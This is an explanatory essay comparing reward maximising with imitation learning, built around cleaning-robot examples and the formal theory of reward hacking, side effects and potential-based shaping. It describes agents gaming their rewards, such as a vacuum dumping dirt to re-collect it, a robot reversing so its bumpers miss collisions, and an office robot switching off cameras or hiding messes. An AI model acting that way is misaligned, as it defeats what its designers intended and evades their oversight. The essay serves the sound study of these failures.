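# Objectives for rational agents: how a cleaning robot's goal is gamed or misread, and how maximising compares with imitating people

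## Rational agents, objectives and imitators

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and an objective is whatever its designers build or train it to maximise. A designer can write down an objective and let the machine search for the behaviour that scores highest, or can record how people behave and train the machine to copy them. A machine that maximises may find better ways of doing a task than anyone has shown it, but it pursues the objective as written, and people are often bad at writing objectives. Designers don't have to write an objective for a machine that copies people, but it learns human habits and mistakes along with human skills. Most large AI models are now trained both ways. They first learn to imitate text from the internet, and then learn skills such as mathematics and coding by maximising rewards.

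### Agents and expected utility

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a standard textbook, define an agent by its sensors and its "effectors", the parts that act. A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and a program takes in and puts out strings of bits. The definition is deliberately loose because Russell and Norvig mean it as a tool for analysing systems, not as a strict division of the world into agents and everything else. Even a clock can count as an agent, one that perceives nothing but usually does the right thing.

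An agent's policy is the rule that links its situation to its behaviour. In the usual notation, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The same notation applies whether the policy is a lookup table or a very large neural network.

Judging a policy requires a standard. Russell and Norvig call this standard the performance measure and insist that outside observers set it, because an agent that graded itself might fool itself. They note that people often do this when they decide that they never really wanted what they failed to get. Economists call the standard a utility function, reinforcement learning researchers call it a reward function, and others say "goal function". "Objective" is the general word for all of these. A rational agent picks, from the actions open to it, the one with the best expected score on the objective, given everything it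 has perceived so far and what it knows about its environment.

Whether an action is rational depends on its expected outcome, not its actual one. In the textbook's example, someone sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, notices that there is no traffic, starts to cross, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off a passing airliner. Crossing was still rational, but it would not have been if the person hadn't looked first, because a rational agent also gathers information when it is worth having.

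As a formula, with $e$ for the agent's evidence, $o$ for a possible outcome and $U$ for the utility of that outcome, the choice rule is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a, e)\, U(o)$$

Take a household robot that has to bring a mug and some plates to the kitchen. It can carry the mug separately, or balance it on the plates and save a trip. Suppose the objective gives 10 points for a mug that arrives, 12 for one that arrives without the extra trip, and −40 for a broken one. Suppose also that the mug breaks 2% of the time on its own and 10% of the time on top of the plates. Then:

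- carrying it separately: 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−40) = 9.0
- balancing it on the plates: 0.90 × 12 + 0.10 × (−40) = 6.8

With a penalty of −40 for breakage, the robot makes the extra trip. If the penalty is changed to −10, the extra trip scores 9.6 and balancing the mug on the plates scores 9.8, so the robot balances the mug. Only the penalty has changed, not the robot's competence or knowledge.

Real tasks run over many steps. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the agent's goal as a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards from the starting state $s_0$ onwards,

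$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

which is the same rule applied to whole courses of action. Designers often also shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per step. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84, so the agent has a reason to hurry. How much it should hurry is one more preference that somebody has to express as a number.

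Philosophers dispute whether the rule captures all rational preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that no common scale can compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. A mug that belonged to someone's grandmother is a fair example of the second challenge, since it isn't obvious that any number of saved trips would make up for losing it. An engineer who wants the robot to choose will probably have to assign the mug a number anyway.

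### Intended objectives and proxies

The intended objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Often nobody can measure it directly, so designers use a measurable stand-in called a proxy objective. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^\star$ for the intended objective and $\tilde r$ for the proxy, and call a reward misspecified whenever $\tilde r$ fails to preserve the ranking given by $r^\star$. The mug example shows that getting the order of outcomes right isn't enough. Whether the penalty for breakage is 10 or 40, a quick safe arrival beats a slow safe arrival, and both beat breakage. But if the household's real loss is 40 and the objective puts it at 10, the robot takes the wrong action.

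Gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats the intended one, as when a vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dirt brings in more dirt to collect. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a formal version by Skalse and colleagues, in which a proxy is hackable if it scores some policy strictly higher than another that is strictly better by the true reward. The robot with the low breakage penalty meets this definition, although few people would call its behaviour cheating. Almost every proxy meets it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof, also by Skalse and colleagues, that a proxy is unhackable only if either the proxy or the true reward is constant (leaving aside proxies that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does). Calling a proxy hackable is therefore a fairly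 weak criticism, because, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out, it leaves open whether the policy an agent ends up with does harm or good.

Misreading is a different failure, in which an agent acts on an interpretation of an instruction or objective that its author did not have in mind. A robot told to clear the table might put away a half-finished jigsaw. The instruction fits more than one job, and the robot has not exploited a loophole in a score. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* describes users' instructions to AI agents in similar terms. The prompt is a lossy version of the user's intent, and the missing part includes unstated requirements and alternatives that the user had already rejected without recording why. The paper counts any agent that satisfies the prompt to the letter while violating the intent as a reward hacker. That seems too broad, because the remedies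 differ. A clarifying question would have prevented the robot's mistake, but would do little about a loophole that an agent exploits for reward.

The robot may also cause side effects, which are changes that people care about but the objective neither rewards nor penalises. If the objective counts only mugs, spilling coffee on the carpet is a side effect.

### Learning from rewards and learning from people

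Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions followed by higher reward become more likely. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, illustrate it with a home cleaning robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot gets positive rewards for actions that bring it closer to the goal, such as placing the mug in the sink, and negative rewards for failures, such as breaking the mug. Over many attempts it should arrive at a policy with a high total reward. The robot doesn't need demonstrations, but someone must supply the reward, and no one knows the formula for a task like writing a helpful answer. For such tasks, developers often use a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to predict how people would rate an output. In the standard method, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the judgements are choices between pairs of responses. A reward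 model is still a proxy, and an agent that learns from it is still a maximiser, an agent built or trained to get the highest score on an objective.

Imitation learning uses expert demonstrations instead of a reward. In the standard set-up, according to *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023), the learner knows neither the reward function nor how the world responds to actions. It has a fixed collection of demonstrations, each of which pairs a situation with what an expert did there. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action from the situation, and the learner then acts on its predictions. The result is an imitator, an agent that acts as people did in the demonstrations, as closely as its training allows.

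The usual measure of "nearly" is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

and it is zero when the two are the same. Suppose a person puts dirty mugs in the sink 80% of the time and in the dishwasher 20% of the time, while a robot does each half the time. With the person as $P$, the robot as $Q$ and natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. A robot that always used the sink would have an infinite divergence, because it gives zero probability to something that the person does. Swap $P$ and $Q$, however, and the figure for that same robot is only ln(1/0.8), about 0.22. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the everyday sense, and a designer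 has to decide which way round to use it.

The decision affects the learner's behaviour, so "do what people do" still leaves some room for interpretation. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) explains that with the expert as $P$, the learner tends to spread itself over everything the expert does, while with the roles reversed it tends to settle on one common pattern. Suppose half the demonstrators steer left round a chair and half steer right. A learner that tries to cover both may average them and drive into the chair. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, found that behavioural cloning often interpolates wrongly between different ways of doing a task, and that a method based on the reversed divergence copied such mixed demonstrations more reliably.

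An imitator can also be described as maximising an objective, namely its similarity to people. Osa and Ota (2026), in *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies*, state the goal of imitation learning as finding the policy that differs least from the expert's. If KL divergence is the measure, this is equivalent to maximising the average log-probability that the policy gives to the expert's recorded actions, because the rest of the formula depends only on the expert. An imitator therefore differs from other maximisers in what it maximises. Its objective includes no separate penalty for broken mugs. If the demonstrators drop one mug in fifty, a perfect imitator does too, and a robot that drops fewer is a less accurate imitator.

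### Acting humanly and acting rationally

Whether AI should aim at human behaviour or at good behaviour is an old question. Russell and Norvig sort the field's possible aims by whether a system matches human performance or ideal rationality, and by whether it does so in how it thinks or in how it acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* sets out the four resulting aims in a table. The choice between imitating and maximising concerns two of them, acting humanly and acting rationally.

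The classic standard for acting humanly is Turing's test. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to hidden players and tries to tell the machine from the human. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks a player to add 34957 to 70764, and after about 30 seconds the player answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. A program that maximised correct sums would lose the game, because its perfect arithmetic would give it away. Turing considered this objection later in the paper and replied that a machine built for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes". He also considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, but thought it would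 not matter if a machine could play the game well anyway.

Language models have since played Turing's imitation game well, partly in the way he foresaw. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments with nearly 500 participants, in which interrogators chatted with a person and a language model at the same time and then picked which was the person. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, passed as the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a persona, and 36% of the time when they didn't. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, said that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. It may not measure even that accurately, because a perfect copy of a person would be picked only half the time. Interrogators who picked the machine 73% of the time were going by their idea of how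 people sound, which is only a proxy for how people actually sound.

Russell and Norvig prefer acting rationally, and later editions of their textbook give two reasons. First, the approach is more general than one built on logical inference, because correct inference is only one way to reach the right action. Someone who touches a hot stove, for example, does better to recoil at once than to deliberate. Second, the standard of rationality has a precise and completely general mathematical definition, so a designer can work back from it to designs that provably satisfy it. They think this is largely impossible when the goal is to imitate human behaviour or human thought.

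Generality is an argument against an AI built purely on logic, but not against one that imitates people, since people also recoil from hot stoves. The case against imitation therefore rests on rationality having a mathematical definition. That case is weaker than it looks, because imitation also has a formula, and behavioural cloning is a design that follows from it. Human behaviour itself has no such definition, and a designer knows it only from samples. However, proofs about ideal agents don't carry over easily to real ones either. The textbook concedes that perfect rationality is out of reach in complex environments, where always finding the best action would take too much computation.

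In Russell and Norvig's comparison with aircraft, artificial flight succeeded when engineers and inventors stopped imitating birds, started using wind tunnels and learned about aerodynamics. Aeronautics textbooks do not make it a goal to build machines that pass for birds. The comparison is a good argument about method, but it does not show that maximisers perform better than imitators. It also assumes a dependable way to tell whether the machine worked, which aircraft designers had and the designer of a household robot may not. Where success is harder to measure, designers give the maximiser a proxy, and Russell himself later criticised the assumption that people can give a machine a complete and correct objective.

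For any particular machine, we can ask whether the objective someone wrote down was the one they intended, and what the machine would have done if it had copied people instead.

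## The textbook vacuum cleaner that is paid for collecting dirt

An obvious performance measure for a vacuum-cleaning agent is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook, call this measure plausible but warn in a footnote that some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. The owner wants a clean floor, but the weight of the dirt in the bag is a tempting proxy because it is easier to measure than cleanliness.

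A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* moves the warning into the main text and simplifies the trick. The agent repeatedly cleans up the dirt and dumps it all back on the floor, so it needs no dirt from outside. With a rational agent, "what you ask for is what you get", and this agent is rational by the textbook's definition.

### Scoring the floor instead of the cleaning

The later edition uses the example to support a general rule that designers should base the measure on what they want in the environment, not on how they think the agent should behave. For the vacuum cleaner, that could mean one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with penalties for electricity and noise. Students still learn the rule this way. Drake University's *Intelligent Agents and Environments*, slides for a spring 2026 course, compares a score for dirt cleaned with a score for clean squares. The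 University of Minnesota's *Rational Agents* also lists time spent sucking as a possible measure, but a machine could score very high on it by running all day on a clean floor.

The rule helps because sucking up dirt is only a means to a clean floor. An agent that earns points for sucking up dirt has a reason to keep doing it, and because it can only do so on a dirty floor, it also has a reason to keep the floor dirty. Giving it points for a clean floor instead removes that incentive.

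However, somebody still has to measure the state of the floor. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) presents a simulation in which this measurement goes wrong. The simulated room has 25 cells, four of them dirty, and a bin. The robot can carry one load of dirt at a time to the bin, or it can put a rug over the dirt. Its proxy reward rises whenever a cell stops counting as dirty, so covering dirt with the rug raises it as much as picking the dirt up. The true reward rises only when dirt reaches the bin. The proxy is based on the state of the floor, as the rule recommends, but it measures that state badly because covered dirt no longer counts.

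### A thousand steps on two squares

The textbook's vacuum world has two squares, and the agent runs for 1,000 steps. Suppose both squares start dirty. At each step the agent can suck, move to the other square, dump dirt where it stands, or wait. Dirt never returns by itself. The proxy gives 1 point for each suck that turns a dirty square clean. The intended objective gives 1 point for each clean square, counted after every step.

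The sensible plan is to suck, move, suck and then stop. Only one square is clean after steps 1 and 2, and both are clean after every later step, so the intended score is 1 + 1 + 998 × 2 = 1,998. No plan can beat this, because the agent needs a step to travel between the squares. The same plan scores 2 on the proxy.

An agent can maximise the proxy by alternating between sucking up dirt and dumping it. Each successful suck leaves the agent on a clean square, so it must dump some dirt or move to a dirty square before it can score again. It can therefore score on at most every other step, which limits the proxy to 500, and alternating reaches that limit.

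How much the household benefits depends on where the agent sucks up and dumps the dirt. If the agent never leaves the first square, the other stays dirty and the first is clean only after each of the 500 sucks, so the intended score is 500. If the agent cleans the first square, then moves to the second and does its sucking and dumping there, the first square contributes 1,000 points. The second contributes 499, one after each suck, plus 1 more if the agent waits on the last step instead of dumping. That makes 1,500, the highest intended score possible with a proxy score of 500. Both plans get that proxy score, so the proxy gives the agent no reason to choose the second.

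Suppose a robot learns from a person who stands idle for two steps and then cleans both squares. If it copies the person perfectly, no squares are clean for the first two steps, one is clean for the next two, and both are clean for the remaining 996, so it scores 2 + 996 × 2 = 1,994.

| Behaviour | Proxy score | Intended score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean both squares and stop | 2 | 1,998 |
| Copy the person who idles for two steps | 2 | 1,994 |
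| Clean one square, then suck and dump on the other | 500 | 1,500 |
| Suck and dump on the first square only | 500 | 500 |

The copy scores 4 points less than the best possible plan, because it wastes two steps and each lowers the score by 2 points. The proxy maximiser scores at least 498 points less than the best plan. So in this world, copying a slightly lazy person is much better than maximising the wrong objective and slightly worse than maximising the right one.

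That ordering depends on how lazy the person is. If the person idles for 250 steps, the copy scores 1,498, less than the better of the two proxy maximisers. If the person idles for 750 steps, it scores 498, less than both. The comparison also assumes that the robot copies perfectly and that the maximiser finds the trick with the dumped dirt. An agent that learns by trial and error might never find it, and would then look well behaved.

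The measure in the "intended" column is also somebody's choice. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* points out that an agent that does a mediocre job all the time can produce the same average cleanliness as one that works energetically and takes long breaks. Here, one clean square throughout scores 1,000, and so do two clean squares for half the time. Scores also depend on whether movement is penalised. The textbook's simplest vacuum program sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square, so it too scores 1,998, but it never stops moving. Drake University suggests subtracting a point for every move. The program makes 998 moves, so its score falls to 1,000, while the agent that stops after cleaning loses only 1 point.

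### Charging for dumped dirt

A designer who wants to keep rewarding the agent for collecting dirt could penalise it for putting dirt back. The University of Washington course slides *Agents and environments* suggest a large penalty for dumping, but 1 point is enough, because it cancels the point earned by sucking the dirt up again. An agent that sucks and dumps on the first square for the whole run now scores 500 − 500 = 0, while one that cleans both squares and stops scores 2.

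The theory behind this repair comes from work on reward shaping, in which designers add rewards for partial progress because the final reward is too rare to learn from. These added rewards can backfire. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it, step away and touch it again instead of trying to win. Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded progress towards a goal, and the agent learned to ride in a loop that collected the reward repeatedly.

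Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 which additions are safe. The designer picks a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives every state a number, and adds

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent goes from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The potential works like altitude on a walk. Someone who returns to the starting point has climbed exactly as far as they have descended, whatever route they took. If the soccer player's potential is 1 when it touches the ball and 0 otherwise, it pays back on stepping away what it earned on contact. If the cyclist's potential rises as it gets closer to the goal, riding away costs what riding back earns.

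For the vacuum cleaner, let $\Phi$ be the number of clean squares and ignore discounting, so that $\gamma = 1$. A successful suck then earns 1, dumping dirt on a clean square costs 1, and moving or waiting earns nothing. These are exactly the rewards of the proxy with the dumping charge. Over a run of $T$ steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

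Both squares start dirty, so $\Phi(s_0) = 0$, and the agent's total is simply the number of clean squares after the last step.

The repaired proxy therefore still doesn't reward keeping the floor clean before the end. An agent can wait for 997 steps, then suck, move and suck, and collect the full 2 points. Its intended score is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, out of a possible 1,998. The agent that cleans one square and then sucks and dumps on the other also gets 2 points, since it makes 500 sucks and 498 dumps. Dumping no longer raises the agent's final score, but it doesn't lower it either, as long as the agent cleans up before the end.

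Removing the agent's ability to dump dirt has much the same result. Dharna and colleagues distinguish reward hacking that exploits a flawed reward from reward hacking that exploits a badly constrained environment, and note that designers usually fix the second kind by changing the environment. The textbook does this, perhaps unintentionally. When it shows that the simple vacuum program is rational, it allows only three actions (left, right and suck) and assumes that clean squares stay clean. An agent in that world cannot recycle dirt, but if it earned points per suck, it could still put off the cleaning until the last three steps.

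A shaping reward is an addition to an objective and cannot replace one, so none of this is a flaw in the shaping theorem. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the result that adding a potential-based reward to a discounted task leaves the best policies unchanged. Apart from rescaling the reward, this is the only form of change that a designer who knows nothing about the task's rewards or dynamics can be sure will have this property. With a bounded potential and endless discounted steps, the additions sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. In a task that ends, the last potential must not depend on the agent's actions, so designers usually set it to zero. In the vacuum world the last potential does depend on them, which is the only reason the repaired proxy rewards cleaning.

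*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a paper about navigation with a limited view, shows that such shaping rewards can do little alone. In its task, an agent that dies receives the same discounted total of shaping rewards as one that reaches the goal, so only the task's own reward distinguishes the two outcomes. Discounting does let an agent gain a little from some loops, but at most about 0.06 for a loop of six steps.

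Discounting also changes the verdict on the dumping charge. With a factor of 0.99, a charge of exactly 1 no longer fits the formula, which would pay only 0.99 for the first suck. An identity in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* makes it possible to split the vacuum cleaner's reward at each step into two parts:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + 0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

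The part in brackets is potential-based and adds up to practically the same total for every policy. The rest gives a reward of 0.01 for each clean square at each step, which is the intended objective scaled down by a factor of 100, with early steps counting for more. A designer who discounts and subtracts 1 for each dump has therefore repaired the objective, but one who follows the formula exactly and adds no other reward has given the agent almost no reason to clean.

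### Hackable pairs of objectives

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define hackability relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected totals that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

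Both inequalities are strict, so ties do not count.

The vacuum cleaner's original proxy fails this test. Switching from cleaning both squares to repeatedly sucking up and dumping dirt raises the proxy score from 2 to 500 and lowers the intended score from 1,998 to 1,500 or less. The proxy with a penalty for dumping and no discounting also fails. An agent that cleans one square and stops gets a proxy score of 1 and an intended score of 1,000, while an agent that waits until the last three steps to clean both squares gets a proxy score of 2 and an intended score of 4.

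Whether a pair of objectives is hackable depends on the policies in the set. Suppose the vacuum cleaner can only do nothing, copy the idle person, or clean both squares immediately. These policies score 0, 2 and 2 on the original proxy, and 0, 1,994 and 1,998 on the intended objective. No switch between them raises one score and lowers the other, so the pair is unhackable, even though the proxy scores the last two equally.

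A fourth policy chooses at random at the start, cleaning immediately with probability 0.999 and otherwise doing nothing all day. It averages 1.998 on the proxy and about 1,996 on the intended objective. Copying the person scores higher on the proxy but lower on the intended objective, so adding this policy makes the pair of objectives hackable without any dumping.

The central theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every small adjustment of that policy's action probabilities. On any such set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank the policies in the same order or at least one of them gives every policy the same score. The set of all policies that choose actions based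 on the current state meets this condition. So does the set of all policies within some fixed margin of the best score, however small the margin, so the theorem still applies when only good policies are considered.

The theorem holds because a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums weight behaviour differently, and the agent can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction, some adjustment will raise one and lower the other.

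The conclusion is different for a finite set of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies (those that never choose at random) in these environments. If at least two policies in the set differ in how often they take some action in some state, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that ranks the policies differently and does not give them all the same score.

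Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean or skip each of three rooms, giving it eight policies. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth more. A proxy that values all three rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the last value rises to 3, because that room is then worth more than the other two together.

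The exception for finite sets may have little practical value. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, an Alignment Forum summary of the paper, explains that the unhackable partner can be a tiny alteration of the original reward that behaves almost identically on the listed policies. Still, the condition belongs in the theorem, and some later work, such as *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, leaves it out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the condition and uses it, proving that its repaired reward is not hackable relative to a set of just two policies, the best one under that reward and a reference policy. This guarantee is modest, but the theorem would seem to rule it out if the condition were omitted.

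The theorem is also easy to overrate. The definition of hackability treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a proxy counts as hackable even if the only policy it scores too low is one that no training run would ever find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition arguably too strict, mainly because of such cases.

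They advise limiting the policies an agent can adopt, limiting how hard it optimises, or using methods that do not maximise a reward, such as imitation learning. Imitation itself works partly by limiting the policies. In the vacuum world, the agent that copies a person never dumps dirt because the person never did, so it never reaches 1,998.

### The vacuum that drove backwards

A hobbyist reportedly connected a neural network to a robot vacuum to teach it to get around without bumping into things. The training rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, because the sensors were in front. This is an anecdote from a social-media post, so it doesn't show how often real robots do this, but the mechanism is believable.

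The hobbyist cared about collisions and penalised bumper presses, which are a good proxy for collisions only while the robot drives forwards. Driving backwards kept the sensors from detecting collisions but made the furniture no safer. Adding a penalty to cancel the reward from a repeated cycle of actions would not help, because there is no cycle here. A sensor at the back would help, and a penalty for reversing might too, although a robot vacuum sometimes has to reverse out of a corner. A robot that learned from recordings of a person steering it would probably drive forwards, and it would hit whatever the person tended to hit.

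## The office cleaning robot that breaks a vase or hides a mess

An office contains many things besides dirt, and a cleaning robot's objective can leave them out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary robot that cleans up messes in an office using ordinary tools. In the simplest case, the robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If it earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer who anticipated this could subtract points for breaking the vase, but would then have to think of the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else the robot could damage.

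The robot that breaks a vase while moving a box isn't gaming its objective, because the designer did want the box moved. But an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so the robot may do a lot of damage for a tiny advantage. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves.

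The same robot can also fail by gaming its reward. If it is rewarded for seeing no messes, it can switch off its cameras, cover the messes with something opaque, or hide from people who might tell it about new ones. If it is rewarded for cleaning up messes, it can make more of them, like the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt. And if a designer notices that clean offices use a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using it, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain.

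These failures need different repairs. Scoring the state of the office, as the textbook advises for the vacuum cleaner, would stop the robot from making messes but not from hiding them. Amodei and colleagues point out that capping the reward doesn't help either, because the robot can earn the full capped reward by not looking for messes. They suggest basing the real reward on occasional detailed inspections by a person, and letting the robot learn which easily observed signs predict the result. The robot then gains little by hiding a mess under a rug, provided that the inspector checks there.

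### Accidents with real robot vacuums

Real robot vacuums have had accidents much like the one with the vase. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2021 survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, describes two that newspapers reported. In Florida, a robot ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. The Guardian's headline quoted the maker of the Roomba as saying "we see this a lot". In South Korea, a robot vacuum mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. According to the survey, this problem emerged only after the vacuums reached Asia. The survey lists cultural differences between developers and users among the reasons testing misses such problems.

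Neither robot was gaming its objective, and a better objective might not have been enough. A penalty for pulling hair doesn't help if the robot mistakes hair for dust. The survey describes a similar case in Boston, where self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and wouldn't move. Everyone agreed that the cars should avoid obstacles, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward to startle the birds. Their developers later added it. A person using an ordinary vacuum cleaner would have stopped for the faeces and the hair. A robot that copied people well would have stopped too, but only if it could tell what the person was stopping for.

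### Why leaving things out is costly

If a robot merely ignored whatever its objective left out, omissions would often be harmless. The trouble is that a maximiser has a reason to use those things up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this in a model with the following assumptions:

- The world has $L$ attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility $U$ rises continuously with each of them.
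- A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ determines which states $s$ are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so at the limit, more of one thing means less of another.
- Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$.
- The robot's proxy rises with $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$, and doesn't mention the rest.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy until it gets as close as it can to the highest possible score.

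Their first theorem states that if this process settles on some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. If an unmentioned attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, which would leave room under the constraint to raise an attribute that the proxy does mention. That would increase the proxy score, so the process could not have settled.

Suppose the robot divides 10 units of effort between cleaning floors and taking care of the things around it, and the value to the office is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. An even split gives the maximum value, $\sqrt5 + \sqrt5 \approx 4.47$. A robot that maximises clean floors alone puts no effort into care and gives $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. It would need 20 units of effort to match the even split. Most of the loss comes from giving up the first unit of care, since a split of 9 and 1 already gives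 4.00. A robot that copied a person with a 7–3 split would give 4.38, so here too copying an imperfect person works better than maximising an incomplete objective.

The damage may not show at first. Suppose the office starts with 2 units of effort on floors, 5 on care and 3 unused, for a value of 3.65. The robot can first put the unused effort into floors, which raises the value to 4.47. After that, it takes effort away from care, and the value falls to 3.16, below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a simulated content recommender. Its designers cared about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but its proxy included only the first two.

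In the square-root example the loss is limited because care can't fall below zero. The second theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. It requires that, for every utility level $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Then for any incomplete proxy and any $u$, however low, fully optimising the proxy leaves the person with utility no higher than $u$ if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. The compactness condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

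This can happen if care can go negative, meaning the robot damages things to save effort, perhaps by driving through a partition instead of around it. Suppose the value is $-e^{-f} - e^{-c}$, with $f$ for floors, $c$ for care and $f + c \le 10$. An even split gives about −0.01. Maximising floors gives about −148 if care can fall to −5, and about −22,000 if it can fall to −10.

The theorems assume that every attribute competes with every other. In a real office, breaking a vase in a locked cupboard would not make the floor cleaner, so a robot would have no reason to do it. The reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) were positive on the whole, but the published NeurIPS meta-review records a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. The model seems most relevant to robots that can make many unusual trade-offs, because for them almost everything competes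 with the task.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares trying to include everything in a robot's objective with writing a complete contract, which is usually impossible or too expensive. People who sign an incomplete contract often expect a court to fill in the gaps later, but a robot has no court to consult while it is cleaning.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to calculate how much information a safe objective needs. They consider a very capable agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes. Let $V^\dagger$ be the lowest acceptable average value and $q$ a measure of how well the agent would do by optimising an arbitrary objective (the average value it would achieve plus half the standard deviation). Let $p$ be the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that it could bring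 about any particular outcome. Under their assumptions, the objective must carry at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2 \frac{V^\dagger}{q} + (1 - V^\dagger)\log_2 \frac{1 - V^\dagger}{1 - q}\right]$$

bits of information about what the designer wants. The factor $1/p$ appears because a list of good outcomes has to be long enough to include one that the agent can actually reach.

With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, which is less than the size of a phone photo. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by supposing that each safe outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the designer needs millions or billions of them. Their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, but a robot that has learned not to break one vase has probably learned something about other vases.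 They extend the result to clusters of similar outcomes, but still assume that nothing carries over between clusters. The theorem therefore makes the danger precise but doesn't show that real objectives fall short of the bound.

### Penalties for side effects

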